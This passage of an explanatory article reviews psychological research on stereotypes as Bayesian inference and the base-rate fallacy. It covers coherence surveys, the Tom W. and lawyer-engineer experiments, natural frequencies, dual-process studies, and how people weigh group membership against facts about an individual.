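This person says that 80% of Germans are industrious, ten percentage points less than their other answers imply. McCauley and Stitt measured the correlation between stated and computed values, not whether they matched exactly. The correlation was 0.91, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

They also divided P(T|G) by P(T) to get the diagnostic ratio, which is 80/45, or 1.78, in the illustration. Traits from the stereotype of Germans, such as nationalistic and industrious, had ratios above 1, while traits such as ignorant and impulsive did not. The ratio shows which traits people think distinguish Germans. It uses only two of the four answers, so it doesn't test Bayes' rule.

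### Eight groups and 2,652 participants

Solanki and Cesario ran three studies on eight groups, two for each of sex, sexual orientation, ethnicity and profession. Each participant judged one group, on ten traits in the first study and six in the others. The researchers considered half of the traits stereotypical of the group.

| Study | Participants | Correlation | Diagnostic ratio, stereotypical traits | Diagnostic ratio, other traits |
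|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 652 students | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 800 students | 0.78 | 1.13 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1,200 adults recruited online | 0.79 | 1.20 | 0.77 |

The correlations are large and very similar. The diagnostic ratios are modest. With a ratio of 1.2, for example, someone who thinks that half the world has a trait believes that 60% of the group has it. The ratios also varied between groups. In the second and third studies, the stereotypical traits had ratios above 1 for only about five of the eight groups. In the first study, the supposedly stereotypical traits of lesbians were no more distinctive than the others, possibly because the materials were outdated. The expected difference appeared once the researchers switched to traits that students had listed as common stereotypes.

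In the third study, participants' scores on a test of reasoning with visual patterns had almost no relationship with how well their stated and computed values agreed (a correlation of 0.04). Solanki and Cesario report that liberals followed Bayes' rule more closely than conservatives, but the evidence is weak because the correlation was only 0.10 in size, it held only for the non-stereotypical traits, and there was no similar result in the second study.

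These surveys don't test whether people's beliefs are true. Solanki and Cesario describe themselves as "agnostic on the issue of accuracy". Other surveys measure accuracy by comparing beliefs with real figures.

### Why lawyers were an exception

Lawyers were the only group for which the correlation in the first study was not statistically significant, and the estimates for lawyers, lesbians and gay people were imprecise in all three studies. Solanki and Cesario trace this to P(G), the participant's estimate of the share of the world's people who belong to the group. For these three groups, it mostly fell between 1% and 20%. Because P(G) is the denominator, someone who says 1% gets a computed value twenty times as high as someone who says 20% and gives the same answers otherwise. The denominator matters much less for a large group such as women, where raising the estimate from 45% to 55%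 lowers the computed value by less than a fifth.

Respondents can also easily give impossible answers when a group is small. If 1% of people are lawyers and 10% are rich, lawyers can make up at most a tenth of the rich, even if every lawyer is rich. A respondent who guesses that 20% of rich people are lawyers has implied that 200% of lawyers are rich. Few people would notice the contradiction without doing the arithmetic.

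### Answers that followed how favourable a trait was

The results for Black people were odd in a different way. In the first study, participants rated favourable traits as more common among Black people than in the world as a whole, and unfavourable traits as less common, whether or not the traits were stereotypical. The stereotypical traits were athletic, poor, criminal, aggressive and loud, and the others were loving, understanding, mature, secretive and enthusiastic. In the second study, the researchers took the traits from students' lists of what other people believe. Most of the stereotypical traits again had diagnostic ratios below 1, and all the others had ratios above 1. Students evidently knew the stereotypes but didn't reproduce them in their own estimates.

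Solanki and Cesario suspected that participants were trying not to seem prejudiced, but scores on a questionnaire about how strongly they try to control prejudiced reactions didn't predict the pattern. Political views predicted it in the second study, where conservatives separated stereotypical traits from other traits more than liberals did. That correlation was 0.27 among 91 people and fell to a non-significant 0.15 in the third study. Participants may have been hiding their beliefs or may have rejected the stereotypes.

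A test of coherence can't detect when someone lowers both their estimate of how many Black people are criminals and their estimate of how many criminals are Black, because the four answers can still fit together. Answers about Black people gave one of the more precise correlations, unlike those about lawyers.

### A lower correlation among Black Americans

Most participants in these studies were White, and several of the groups they judged were minorities. Mulwa and Triki (2025), in *Stereotyping as Bayesian Inference among Black Adults in the U.S.*, put similar questions to 870 Black American adults. They reused groups and traits from those studies and added new ones, including stereotypes about White people and police officers. The correlation between participants' stated judgements and the Bayesian figures was 0.34.

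Mulwa and Triki's correlation of 0.34 is about half the 0.64 they give for Solanki and Cesario. The original article reported 0.78 to 0.80, but those figures presumably come from a different calculation, so they shouldn't be compared with 0.34. Mulwa and Triki changed both the respondents and some of the groups, and either change could explain the difference. Black respondents might hold less coherent beliefs about the old groups, for instance, or people of any background might hold less coherent beliefs about the police. When they reported the result, Mulwa and Triki were running another experiment to find out why the correlation was lower. For now, the high correlations are well established only for samples and groups like the original ones.

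### Errors that leave the correlation high

A high correlation is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems. The table below shows one respondent's judgements of four traits of Germans. The first row is the illustration from above, and the others are invented. The last two columns show the computed values if the respondent estimates that Germans make up 30% or 10% of the world's people.

| Trait | Stated P(T\|G) | P(T) | P(G\|T) | Computed, P(G) = 30% | Computed, P(G) = 10% |
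|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrious | 80% | 45% | 60% | 90% | 270% |
| Nationalistic | 70% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 225% |
| Impulsive | 30% | 40% | 20% | 27% | 80% |
| Ignorant | 25% | 45% | 15% | 22.5% | 67.5% |

If P(G) is 30%, the answers are nearly coherent. If it is 10%, every computed value is three times as high and two are impossible, but the correlation with the stated values remains above 0.99, because multiplying all the values by the same positive number doesn't change a correlation. A survey about a single group, such as the one from 1978, therefore can't detect an error in P(G) that affects every trait equally.

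A correlation that pools several groups is a harder test, because people may overestimate one group's size more than another's. Solanki and Cesario's correlation of 0.80 is more impressive in this respect than McCauley and Stitt's 0.91. Some of the errors may still cancel, since someone who greatly overestimates the number of lawyers will probably also overestimate how many rich people are lawyers.

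Respondents can also pass the test while confusing P(T|G) with P(G|T). Suppose someone thinks that 45% of people are industrious and 30% are German, and answers 80% both for the share of Germans who are industrious and for the share of industrious people who are German. Bayes' rule then gives a computed value of 120% for the share of Germans who are industrious. If they make the same mistake about other traits that they also think 45% of people have, every computed value will be one and a half times the stated one, and the correlation between them will be perfect.

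A high correlation can also arise because some traits are more common than others in every group. A respondent might think that 70% of all people are loving and 5% are criminals. They say that 77% of a particular group are loving and 4.5% are criminals, which makes the group better than average on both traits. But their answers about what share of all loving people and of all criminals belong to the group imply 63% and 5.5%, which makes it worse than average on both. Despite this contradiction, the stated and computed values are both high for loving and both low for criminal, so a longer list of such traits would show a strong correlation.

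A stricter test would compare P(T|G)/P(T) with P(G|T)/P(G), which are equal under Bayes' rule. Both measure how far the group differs from the general population, so they can't agree just because a trait is common or rare. In the German illustration they are 1.78 and 2.0, which is reasonably close. For the respondent above they are 1.1 and 0.9 for loving, and 0.9 and 1.1 for criminal, so the respondent's estimates contradict each other.

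People's estimates could fit together perfectly and still be false, like those of Ruth, the invented observer of group A. The correlation also can't show whether people exaggerate or understate the differences between groups, because either error can leave the traits in much the same order.

### Averages and individual answers

Solanki and Cesario's main correlations use answers averaged across people. The first study paired eight groups with ten traits, and the reported statistics correspond to 80 data points, one per pair, with each combining the answers of roughly 80 people. Averaging can hide a lot of incoherence in individuals' answers. If one person says 90% when their other answers imply 50%, and another says 50% when theirs imply 90%, the stated and implied values both average 70%.

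*Testing Impression Formation from a Bayesian Perspective* (Solanki, 2024), a dissertation, applies the same method to judgements of particular people, and individual answers fit together much less well there. In the first experiment, 590 students read about fourteen people and learned one category for each, such as lawyer. They judged how likely the lawyer was to be rich, then estimated how many people are rich, how many rich people are lawyers and how many people are lawyers. Solanki averaged each student's answers over the fourteen people and found a correlation of only 0.24 between the likelihoods students stated and those computed from their other three estimates using Bayes' rule. Most individual answers were more than 20 points from the Bayesian figure.

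The students' stated probabilities averaged 60%, which is too low or too high depending on how the Bayesian answer is calculated. Computing it for each student and then averaging gives 77%, 17 points above the stated average, which would suggest that the students were too cautious. Putting the average answers to the three component questions (43.4%, 44.4% and 45.8%) into Bayes' rule instead gives 43.4 × 44.4 / 45.8, or about 42%, which is 18 points below the stated average. The first method gives enormous weight to anyone who named a very small figure for the size of a group. Many of its computed values were far above 100%, so their standard deviation was 179 points.

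Some of the mismatch may also come from the response scale. The students gave the three component estimates as percentages, but they judged each person on a scale whose midpoint meant "uncertain". A student who believed that 20% of lawyers were rich might reasonably choose 50 to express uncertainty about a lawyer they knew nothing else about. The calculation would then use that answer as a 50% chance that the lawyer was rich.

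In the second experiment, 540 students learned about a behaviour as well as a category, for example that a person was female and cried often. The correlation, again calculated from each student's averages, rose to 0.63, but it would also be high if students who gave large numbers to one question gave large numbers to the others. Across the individual answers, the correlation was 0.17. It fell to 0.01 after Solanki controlled for the three component answers, so the Bayesian combination predicted almost nothing about the stated judgement that the separate answers didn't already predict.

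This is a severe test, because a few extreme computed values can obscure a real relationship. Leaving out the values above 100% raises the correlation from 0.17 to 0.47, but it also removes the answers that break the rule most plainly, so 0.47 overstates how well the students' estimates fit together. Solanki also calculated the correlation separately for each student across the fourteen people. It averaged 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second, and neither figure was statistically significant.

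Solanki warns against drawing firm conclusions from the correlations alone, and cites the psychologist Lee Jussim's argument that such tests don't measure how large the discrepancies are. The dissertation doesn't overturn the results for groups, because the tasks differed. Participants in the group surveys judged many traits of one group, while these students switched between people, categories and traits, which probably made their answers more variable. People may well be more coherent about groups than about individuals, but the correlation of 0.80 between averages doesn't show how coherent any one person is.

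## Experiments that state the base rate in words

In the surveys, respondents had to estimate every figure themselves, including the sizes of groups that few of them had ever thought about. An experimenter can remove that uncertainty by stating the base rate. For example, half of the participants read that 30 of 100 people are engineers and 70 are lawyers, while the other half read that 70 are engineers and 30 are lawyers. All of them then read the same description of one of the 100 people and judge how likely he is to be an engineer. The difference between the two halves' answers shows how much the base rate affected their judgements.

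In everyday stereotyping, people usually know a stranger's group and guess his traits, whereas in these problems they know some of his traits and guess his group. Participants therefore use their stereotype of engineers to judge the likelihood ratio, which is how much better the description fits an engineer than a lawyer, and the base rate is the size of the group. Someone who neglects the base rate here relies too heavily on stereotypes. When people judge a trait from a group, the stereotype is itself the base rate, so neglecting it would mean relying too little on stereotypes.

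### Tom W.

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) first tested the idea without stating any figures. They asked 69 people to estimate what percentage of first-year US graduate students were in each of nine fields. Another 65 people read a sketch of Tom W., an intelligent but uncreative student who likes order, writes dull prose enlivened by corny puns and has little sympathy for others. They ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. A third group, 114 psychology graduate students, read the same sketch and were told that a psychologist had written it when Tom was still at school, using projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous images. They ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

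The table gives the results for five of the nine fields. A rank of 1 means most similar or most likely.

| Field | Estimated share of students | Mean similarity rank | Mean likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

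Across all nine fields, the likelihood ranks had a correlation of 0.97 with the similarity ranks and −0.65 with the estimated shares. The largest fields happened to be the ones that Tom resembled least, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that the students took a larger share as evidence against a field.

More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, which had almost three times as many students. That ranking could still be right, since the sketch would only have to be three times as common among computer science students as among humanities and education students. Kahneman and Tversky's criticism depends on how little the students trusted the evidence. The students' median estimate was that a first choice based on projective tests would be correct 23% of the time. Always guessing humanities and education would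 have been correct 20% of the time, by the first group's estimates. But a method that is poor on average can occasionally produce an informative sketch, so we can't tell from the 23% how much weight this one deserved.

A second study dealt with the problem by telling participants how reliable the evidence was. They read five sketches of fourteen-year-old boys who had since become graduate students. The experimenters told 55 participants that people like them predicted correctly from such sketches about 55% of the time, and told another 50 that the figure was 27%. Less reliable evidence should have moved the second group's rankings of the fields towards the base rates, but the average correlation with the base rates was 0.16 in that group and 0.13 in the other. The second group was less confident in its first choices, but still gave them a 56% chance of being correct, about twice the 27% it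 had been told. Participants also ranked the fields for a student called Don, about whom they knew nothing else, and these rankings correlated 0.74 with the estimated shares. They knew roughly how large the fields were but used that knowledge only when they had no sketch.

### Engineers and lawyers

In the best-known of the 1973 experiments, 85 participants read that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. Another 86 read that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then judged the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred. They expected a bonus for answers close to those of experts. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative 45-year-old man who has no interest in politics and enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

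Suppose the description fits 80% of engineers and 20% of lawyers. If there are 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, it fits 24 engineers and 14 lawyers, so the chance that Jack is an engineer is 24 in 38, or 63%. If there are 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, it fits 56 engineers and 6 lawyers, so the chance is 56 in 62, or 90%.

Kahneman and Tversky couldn't know what likelihood ratio each participant had in mind, but their design made it unnecessary. The ratio multiplies the prior odds in both groups and cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's:

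(70/30) / (30/70) = 5.44

The second group should therefore give odds 5.44 times as high that a man is an engineer, whatever the description. If the first group gives him a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second should give him an 84% chance.

The averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%. The difference was statistically significant, but much smaller than Bayes' rule requires. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 summary, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described the two groups' answers as essentially the same, which overstated how much participants had neglected the base rate.

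Participants also judged a man knowing only that he came from the hundred. Their median answers were 30% and 70%, which matched the base rates. One of the five descriptions was of Dick, an able and motivated man of 30 whose colleagues like him. The description was meant to fit engineers and lawyers equally well, so the correct answers were again 30% and 70%. Both groups gave a median of 50%. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people treat worthless evidence differently from no evidence. On their account, participants judge by similarity, and Dick is equally similar to both stereotypes. Some participants may also have chosen 50% to say that the description didn't help.

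Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, applied the same explanation to the Linda problem, which states no base rate and so tests only coherence. In the version that *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* reproduces, 85% of participants thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that much of the effect comes from ambiguous wording and that the effect disappears when the question asks about frequencies. Hertwig, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers tested this together. Cheng, Fong and colleagues later repeated that study with 1,032 people and again found the error for Linda.

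### Whether the base rate applies to this person

*The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996) reviewed the experiments and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree, so underweighting is a better description than neglect. Some psychologists had regarded neglect as an established fact by 1980. People use base rates more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem can be expressed in frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the description.

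The lawyer-engineer result is consistent with his reading, because a difference of 5 points is not zero, and with the older one, because 5 points is a small fraction of what Bayes' rule requires. Researchers will usually report that people use base rates if they test for any effect, and that people make an error if they test for the full effect.

Koehler also objected to the Bayesian standard. He pointed out, as Mandel later did, that participants may not share the experimenter's assumptions. He added that base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable, and people may lose nothing by ignoring a base rate if their other evidence already contains the same information. A commentary published with the review, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), agreed that research should use a wider range of methods but defended laboratory experiments and the Bayesian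 standard. It suggested that Koehler may have overstated his case.

The base rate in the lawyer-engineer problem is relevant only if the description was drawn at random, as Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) pointed out in *Presentation and Content*. National employment figures, for example, are a poor guide to the profession of a man you meet at a dean's birthday party, because deans don't invite people at random. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that the draw was random, but Jack's description fits an engineer so closely that some may have doubted it.

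Gigerenzer and his colleagues repeated the experiment with 97 students in Constance. About half read the usual assurance. The others watched the experimenter fold ten sheets of paper, marked E or L in the stated proportions, and drop them into an urn. Each student then drew one sheet. They did this with six urns. All ten sheets in an urn secretly carried the same description, so every student judged the same six men.

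The students' mean answers, as probabilities that the man was an engineer, included these:

| Description | Told of a random draw: 30% engineers | Told of a random draw: 70% engineers | Drew it themselves: 30% engineers | Drew it themselves: 70% engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 71.4% | 81.3% | 64.4% | 79.5% |
| Thomas, a real lawyer or engineer | 45.8% | 62.5% | 46.0% | 69.0% |
| Dick (uninformative) | 60.0% | 61.2% | 55.6% | 73.4% |
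| Average of all six | 46.8% | 56.6% | 43.9% | 61.2% |
| No description | 28.0% | 68.8% | 28.6% | 69.9% |

The base rate changed the average answer by 9.8 points among students who only read about the draw and by 17.3 points among those who made it themselves. Bayes' rule would have changed it by about 28 points in both groups. On a scale from 0 for complete neglect of the base rate to 1 for Bayes' rule, the first group scored 0.35 and the second 0.63. The groups differed most in their answers about Dick. Students who only read about the draw gave him nearly the same probability under both base rates, while the answers of those who made it differed by almost 18 points.

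Each condition had only 24 or 25 students, and those who drew the sheets took part alone while the others worked in small groups. Handling sheets marked E and L may also have drawn attention to the base rate, whether or not the students had doubted the assurance. Doubt can't fully explain the original result, since even students who made the draw fell well short of Bayes' rule. In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and his colleagues used a football problem with the same structure, expecting everyday experience to have taught people how to think about it, and the answers were indistinguishable from Bayesian ones.

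Participants may also assume that Jack's hobbies are relevant because the experimenter mentions them, as people usually mention facts in conversation because they are relevant. In one version of the problem, participants relied on the description more when they believed a psychologist had written it than when they believed a computer had assembled it. People seem to give a description more weight when they think someone intended it to be informative, which may explain part of the effect without any general indifference to base rates.

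### Natural frequencies

The other famous challenge concerns how experimenters express the numbers. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) argues that probabilities and percentages are recent inventions, whereas people and other animals have always learned by encountering cases one at a time. A mind that handles counts well might therefore fail with percentages, much as a pocket calculator would fail with Roman numerals.

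They imagine an experienced physician in a society without writing. Over her lifetime she has seen 1,000 people, of whom 10 had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, as did 95 of the 990 who were healthy. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs only two of these counts:

8 / (8 + 95) = 7.8%

Counts of this kind, which keep the proportions in which the cases occurred, are natural frequencies. The physician's numbers are the same as those in the mammography problem, but a modern student receives them as percentages (a base rate, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate) and has to calculate:

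(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage analysed several thousand solutions to problems like this one. When the problems used frequencies, people with no training in statistics used a Bayesian method for up to half of their answers. The format also helped doctors, who gave Bayesian answers 46% of the time in a study that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) discuss.

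Later research found a smaller benefit. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, pooled twenty years of experiments. In the version published the following year, people solved 4% of problems stated in probabilities and 24% of those stated in natural frequencies, which still left about three quarters of the answers wrong. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave a questionnaire to 342 students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were good with numbers.

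Success with natural frequencies also isn't evidence that people give base rates the right weight, because the format removes the need to weigh them. The physician can forget that only 10 people in 1,000 had the disease, because the count of 8 people who had it and tested positive already reflects how rare it is. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage make the same point and regard ignoring the base rate as perfectly rational in such a case.

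This works only if she has met sick and healthy people in their natural proportions. A hospital doctor who had seen 100 sick people and 100 healthy ones would remember the symptom in 80 of the sick and about 10 of the healthy, and would put the chance of disease at 89%. People's experience of social groups can mislead them in the same way. Someone who knows as many engineers as lawyers, in a town where lawyers are far more common, would overestimate the chance that a man like Jack is an engineer, even if he perfectly remembered everyone he had met.

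### How much weight people give to base rates

Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) note in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* that almost all the evidence for neglect comes from problems with very low base rates, high hit rates and low false-alarm rates. These problems may not be typical, and they are the ones in which ignoring the base rate causes the largest errors.

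Kong, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, tested a much wider range of figures. Their 291 participants read about two boxes of red and blue balls. They learned the share of red balls in each box and the base rate, which was the chance that a random process would select the left box. The process selected a box and drew one ball, and participants judged how likely it was that the ball came from the left box. Each person answered 60 questions, drawn from 729 combinations of the three figures, and earned more for accurate answers.

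About 12% of the answers matched Bayes' rule and about 5% ignored the base rate. Another 25% lay between those two values, as they would if people used the base rate but gave it too little weight. The remaining 57% lay outside that range. In 19% of their answers, participants repeated the base rate and ignored the colour of the ball, which is the opposite error to ignoring the base rate.

Kong and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to the base rate, using a modified version of the odds form of Bayes' rule:

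judged odds = (prior odds)^λ × likelihood ratio

When λ (lambda) is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and when λ is 0, the base rate has no influence. The average λ was about 0.45. For a description four times as common among engineers as among lawyers, the different weights would lead to these answers:

| | 30% engineers | 70% engineers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule (λ = 1) | 63% | 90% | 27 points |
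| Average weight (λ = 0.45) | 73% | 85% | 12 points |
| Base rate ignored (λ = 0) | 80% | 80% | None |
| Base rate repeated | 30% | 70% | 40 points |

Few participants were close to the average. Estimates of λ clustered around 0, 0.6 and 1, so some people ignored the base rate, some underweighted it and some gave it full weight. A λ of 1 doesn't prove that someone followed Bayes' rule. A person who ignored the balls and repeated the base rate every time would also get a λ of about 1, because their answers would rise and fall with the base rate as much as the correct ones do.

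Complete neglect of the base rate is more common in some of the classic problems. In one, a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the cab in an accident as belonging to a company that owns 15% of the city's cabs. The chance that the witness is right this time is 41%. Kong and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which about 10% of participants gave the Bayesian answer and 36% ignored the base rate. They attribute the difference from their own results to their wider range of problems and their abstract materials, which involved no story. Boxes of balls evoke no stereotypes either, so the average of 0.45 may not apply to judgements of people.

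Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, measured the error for people too. They asked each of 80 participants what percentage of engineers and of lawyers would fit a description, such as enjoying science fiction and writing code. They then chose base rates that made the Bayesian answer 25%, 50% or 75% for that participant. For instance, someone who thought the description fitted 90% of engineers and 30% of lawyers might read that there were 10 engineers and 90 lawyers. The description would then fit 9 engineers and 27 lawyers, so the correct probability that the person described was an engineer would be 9 in 36, or 25%.

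The median answers were 25%, 50% and 60%. If participants had ignored the base rate, they would have given much the same answer in all three cases, so they evidently used it. On average, though, their answers were too high when the correct one was 25% and too low when it was 75%, and Ferreira and colleagues take this to mean that participants gave the base rate too little weight. A general tendency to answer near the middle of the scale would produce similar averages, although it doesn't easily explain a median of exactly 25%. Individual answers were much less accurate than the medians and missed the Bayesian figure by an average of 20 points. Seeing their own two estimates next to the problem also helped the participants, as did meeting several different base rates in a row, which tends to make people notice base rates.

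### Fast answers and considered ones

Many psychologists explain neglect of base rates with a dual-process theory. In the simplest version, fast, effortless Type 1 thinking produces the stereotypical answer, and slow, deliberate Type 2 thinking sometimes corrects it. If so, people who answer quickly should follow the description, and people who take longer should move towards the base rate.

To test this, researchers use problems with extreme base rates. In one, a study includes 5 engineers and 995 lawyers, and participants decide whether Dan, whose description closely resembles Jack's, is more likely to be an engineer or a lawyer. If the description is four times as common among engineers as among lawyers, the chance that Dan is an engineer is only 2%. It would have to be 199 times as common to make the two professions equally likely, so "lawyer" is the right answer given almost any beliefs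 about engineers. But participants can also reach that answer by looking at the numbers and ignoring the description. These problems therefore show whether people give more weight to the base rate or the description, but little about whether they can combine the two.

A control version reverses the numbers, so that the description and the base rate both favour "engineer". People who wrongly choose "engineer" in the conflicting version tend to take longer and feel less confident than people who choose it in the control version. If the base rate had not affected them, they should have found the two problems equally easy.

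Other researchers ask for two answers to the same problem, the first under a tight deadline and the second with unlimited time. In 2017, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys used this method and also made deliberation harder by giving participants something to remember while they answered. Participants still often gave the correct answer the first time. In the same year, Ian Newman, Maia Gibb and Valerie Thompson found that fast answers already took account of base rates and that slow ones also drew on stereotypes. Both results contradict the simplest dual-process theory. Extra time lets people think about how well the description fits the stereotype as well as about the numbers.

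Ferreira, Soro and colleagues (2022) showed in *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* that noticing a base rate is easier than knowing when it applies. They used problems in which the base rate is irrelevant. In one, a study tests 996 women and 4 men, and Jo is an engineering student who likes to drive around with friends, listening to loud music and drinking beer. The standard version says that everyone was interviewed in the first week. The altered version says that equal numbers of men and women were interviewed in the first week, and that Jo was among those interviewed that week. In the altered version, the chance that Jo is a man, before taking the description into account, is therefore 50%, regardless of the proportion of men in the whole study.

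In the first of four experiments, 86 psychology students read the numbers on one screen and the description on the next, and could press a key to see the numbers again. Across the four experiments, people showed the same signs of conflict whether or not the base rate was relevant, and they often based their answers on the irrelevant base rate. Some of the people who correctly answer "lawyer" in Dan's case may therefore be choosing the larger group out of habit. Because irrelevant numbers also slow responses and lower confidence, these effects in the standard problems are weaker evidence of an intuitive grasp of probability than they seemed.

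The 80 participants whose own estimates determined their base rates also took a cognitive reflection test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored higher were typically closer to the Bayesian figure on individual problems, but their errors were more likely to be in the same direction. The lower scorers' answers were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so more of their errors cancelled out, and they could therefore be the more accurate group when answers were averaged over several problems.

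## Experiments that set group membership against facts about a person

In the lawyer-engineer study, participants guessed a man's group. Social psychologists more often tell participants a person's group, add a fact or two about that person, and ask how assertive, aggressive or intelligent he or she is. The stereotype is then the base rate, and the experimenters look at how much the group still affects participants' judgements when they also know the facts about the person.

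### How much the group should count

Suppose that ability averages 100 points in group A and 110 in group B, and that someone scores 120 on a test. The score reflects real ability but also luck, such as a good night's sleep. The test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores within a group that comes from real differences in ability. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives this estimate:

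estimated ability = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average

With a reliability of 0.8, the estimate for a member of A is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 100, or 116. For a member of B it is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 110, or 118. The ten-point difference between the groups leaves a two-point difference between two people with the same score. Other reliabilities give these estimates:

| Reliability of the test | Member of A | Member of B | Gap |
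|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure luck) | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 115 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 116 | 118 | 2 |
| 1 (no luck) | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The group should therefore matter a lot when the averages are far apart and the personal evidence is poor, and not at all when the averages are equal or the evidence settles the question. It should matter very little after several good tests. If the person takes a second, equally reliable test and again scores 120, the tests' combined reliability is 0.89 and the gap falls to about one point.

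A test's reliability also depends on how much a group's members differ in real ability. If the members within each group, A and B, differed only half as much, the same test would have a reliability of 0.5 instead of 0.8, because luck would account for more of the variation in scores. An observer should therefore rely more on the group average when the members are very alike.

### One assertive act

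In 1980, Anne Locksley and her colleagues asked participants how likely a man or a woman was to be assertive. Some participants knew only the person's sex. Others also read about something the person had done, either informative about assertiveness, such as complaining to a store manager, or uninformative, such as buying a book. As Solanki recounts, participants rated men as more assertive than women when they knew only the sex or had read about an uninformative act. When they had read about an informative act, they rated the two sexes about equally. The researchers concluded that even a little relevant information could remove the effect of a stereotype.

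Rating a man and a woman as equally assertive after learning that both complained looks like an error under Bayes' rule, though many people would find it reassuring. Suppose a participant believes that 60% of men and 40% of women are assertive, and that assertive people are four times as likely as unassertive ones to complain. Given a complaint, the chance that the person is assertive is then 86% for a man and 73% for a woman. A participant who gives both the same rating has ignored the difference in base rates.

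Equal ratings could still be right if a complaint is stronger evidence of assertiveness in a woman, as it would be if unassertive women complain even less than unassertive men do. If the likelihood ratio is 4 for men and 9 for women, the probability that the person is assertive is 86% for both. Kenneth Rasinski and his colleagues repeated the experiment in 1985 and asked participants for the estimates that this calculation needs. The participants did regard assertive behaviour as more informative about women. They again rated the two sexes about equally after an informative act, but their ratings had moved less from their stereotypes than their own estimates required. The researchers saw no sign that participants had ignored the base rate.

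Joachim Krueger and Myron Rothbart (1988) varied the strength of the evidence. Their participants judged how aggressive a construction worker or a housewife was after reading that the person had bought a bestselling author's latest book, complained to a store manager about a product, or beaten a child. The stereotype had less influence when the behaviour was more informative. This is broadly what Bayes' rule requires, although the rule doesn't require the stereotype's influence to decline steadily. The table below uses invented figures for an observer who starts by thinking that 50% of construction workers and 20% of housewives are aggressive.

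| Behaviour | Likelihood ratio | Construction worker | Housewife | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a book | 1 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Complained to a manager | 3 | 75% | 43% | 32 points |
| Beat a child | 50 | 98% | 93% | 5 points |

The complaint makes both people seem more aggressive without narrowing the gap between them. According to Solanki, participants in this experiment and similar ones generally ignored the group once they knew anything about the individual. Ignoring the group would cause a small error in judging someone who beat a child, but a large one in judging someone who complained in a shop.

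### Average effects and the right weight

Psychologists long disagreed about whether group membership or personal facts matter more when people judge someone. According to early theories, people mainly judge others by their group and consider personal facts only when they have a reason to. In 1996, Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard proposed that people use both at once. They modelled an impression as a network of ideas, where compatible ideas strengthen each other and conflicting ones weaken each other until the network settles on the combination that fits best. Thagard and Kunda (1997), in *Making Sense*, treat this as one case of a more general process by which people make sense of each other.

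One of their applications is a shove that could be violent or playful. An observer who associates the man's group with aggression is more likely to see his shove as violent. The stereotype thus affects the observer's judgement of the man both directly and by changing what the observer thinks happened. Bayes' rule allows a prior belief to influence how someone interprets an ambiguous act. But an observer who decides that the shove was violent partly because of the man's group, and then treats the violence as independent evidence about him, has counted the group twice.

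Kunda and Thagard also pooled the existing experiments. *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments* (Rubinstein and Jussim, 2025) reports the average effects as correlations. The average effect on judgements was 0.71 for highly informative personal facts, even when participants also knew the person's group, and 0.25 for the group when participants knew nothing else about the person.

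Lee Jussim draws a broader conclusion from such results in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He argues that people apply stereotypes in an approximately rational way, using them when they have no facts about the person or only ambiguous ones, and mostly setting them aside when the facts are clear and relevant. Whether the stereotypes themselves are accurate is a separate question. He adds that relying on a stereotype usually made judgements of individuals more accurate in the few studies that tested this, though he considers those studies too few for a general conclusion.

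The averages refute the claim that stereotypes make people ignore individual differences, but they are much weaker evidence that people give the group the right weight. In an experiment using the test from the earlier example, participants might judge members of A and B who scored either 80 or 120. Under Bayes' rule, the score should change the estimate by 32 points and the group should change it by 2. The group's effect would be 0 points if participants ignored it and 6 if they gave it three times the proper weight. In all three cases the score would have a far larger effect than the group, so a researcher who only compared the two effects with each other would call the participants roughly rational every time.

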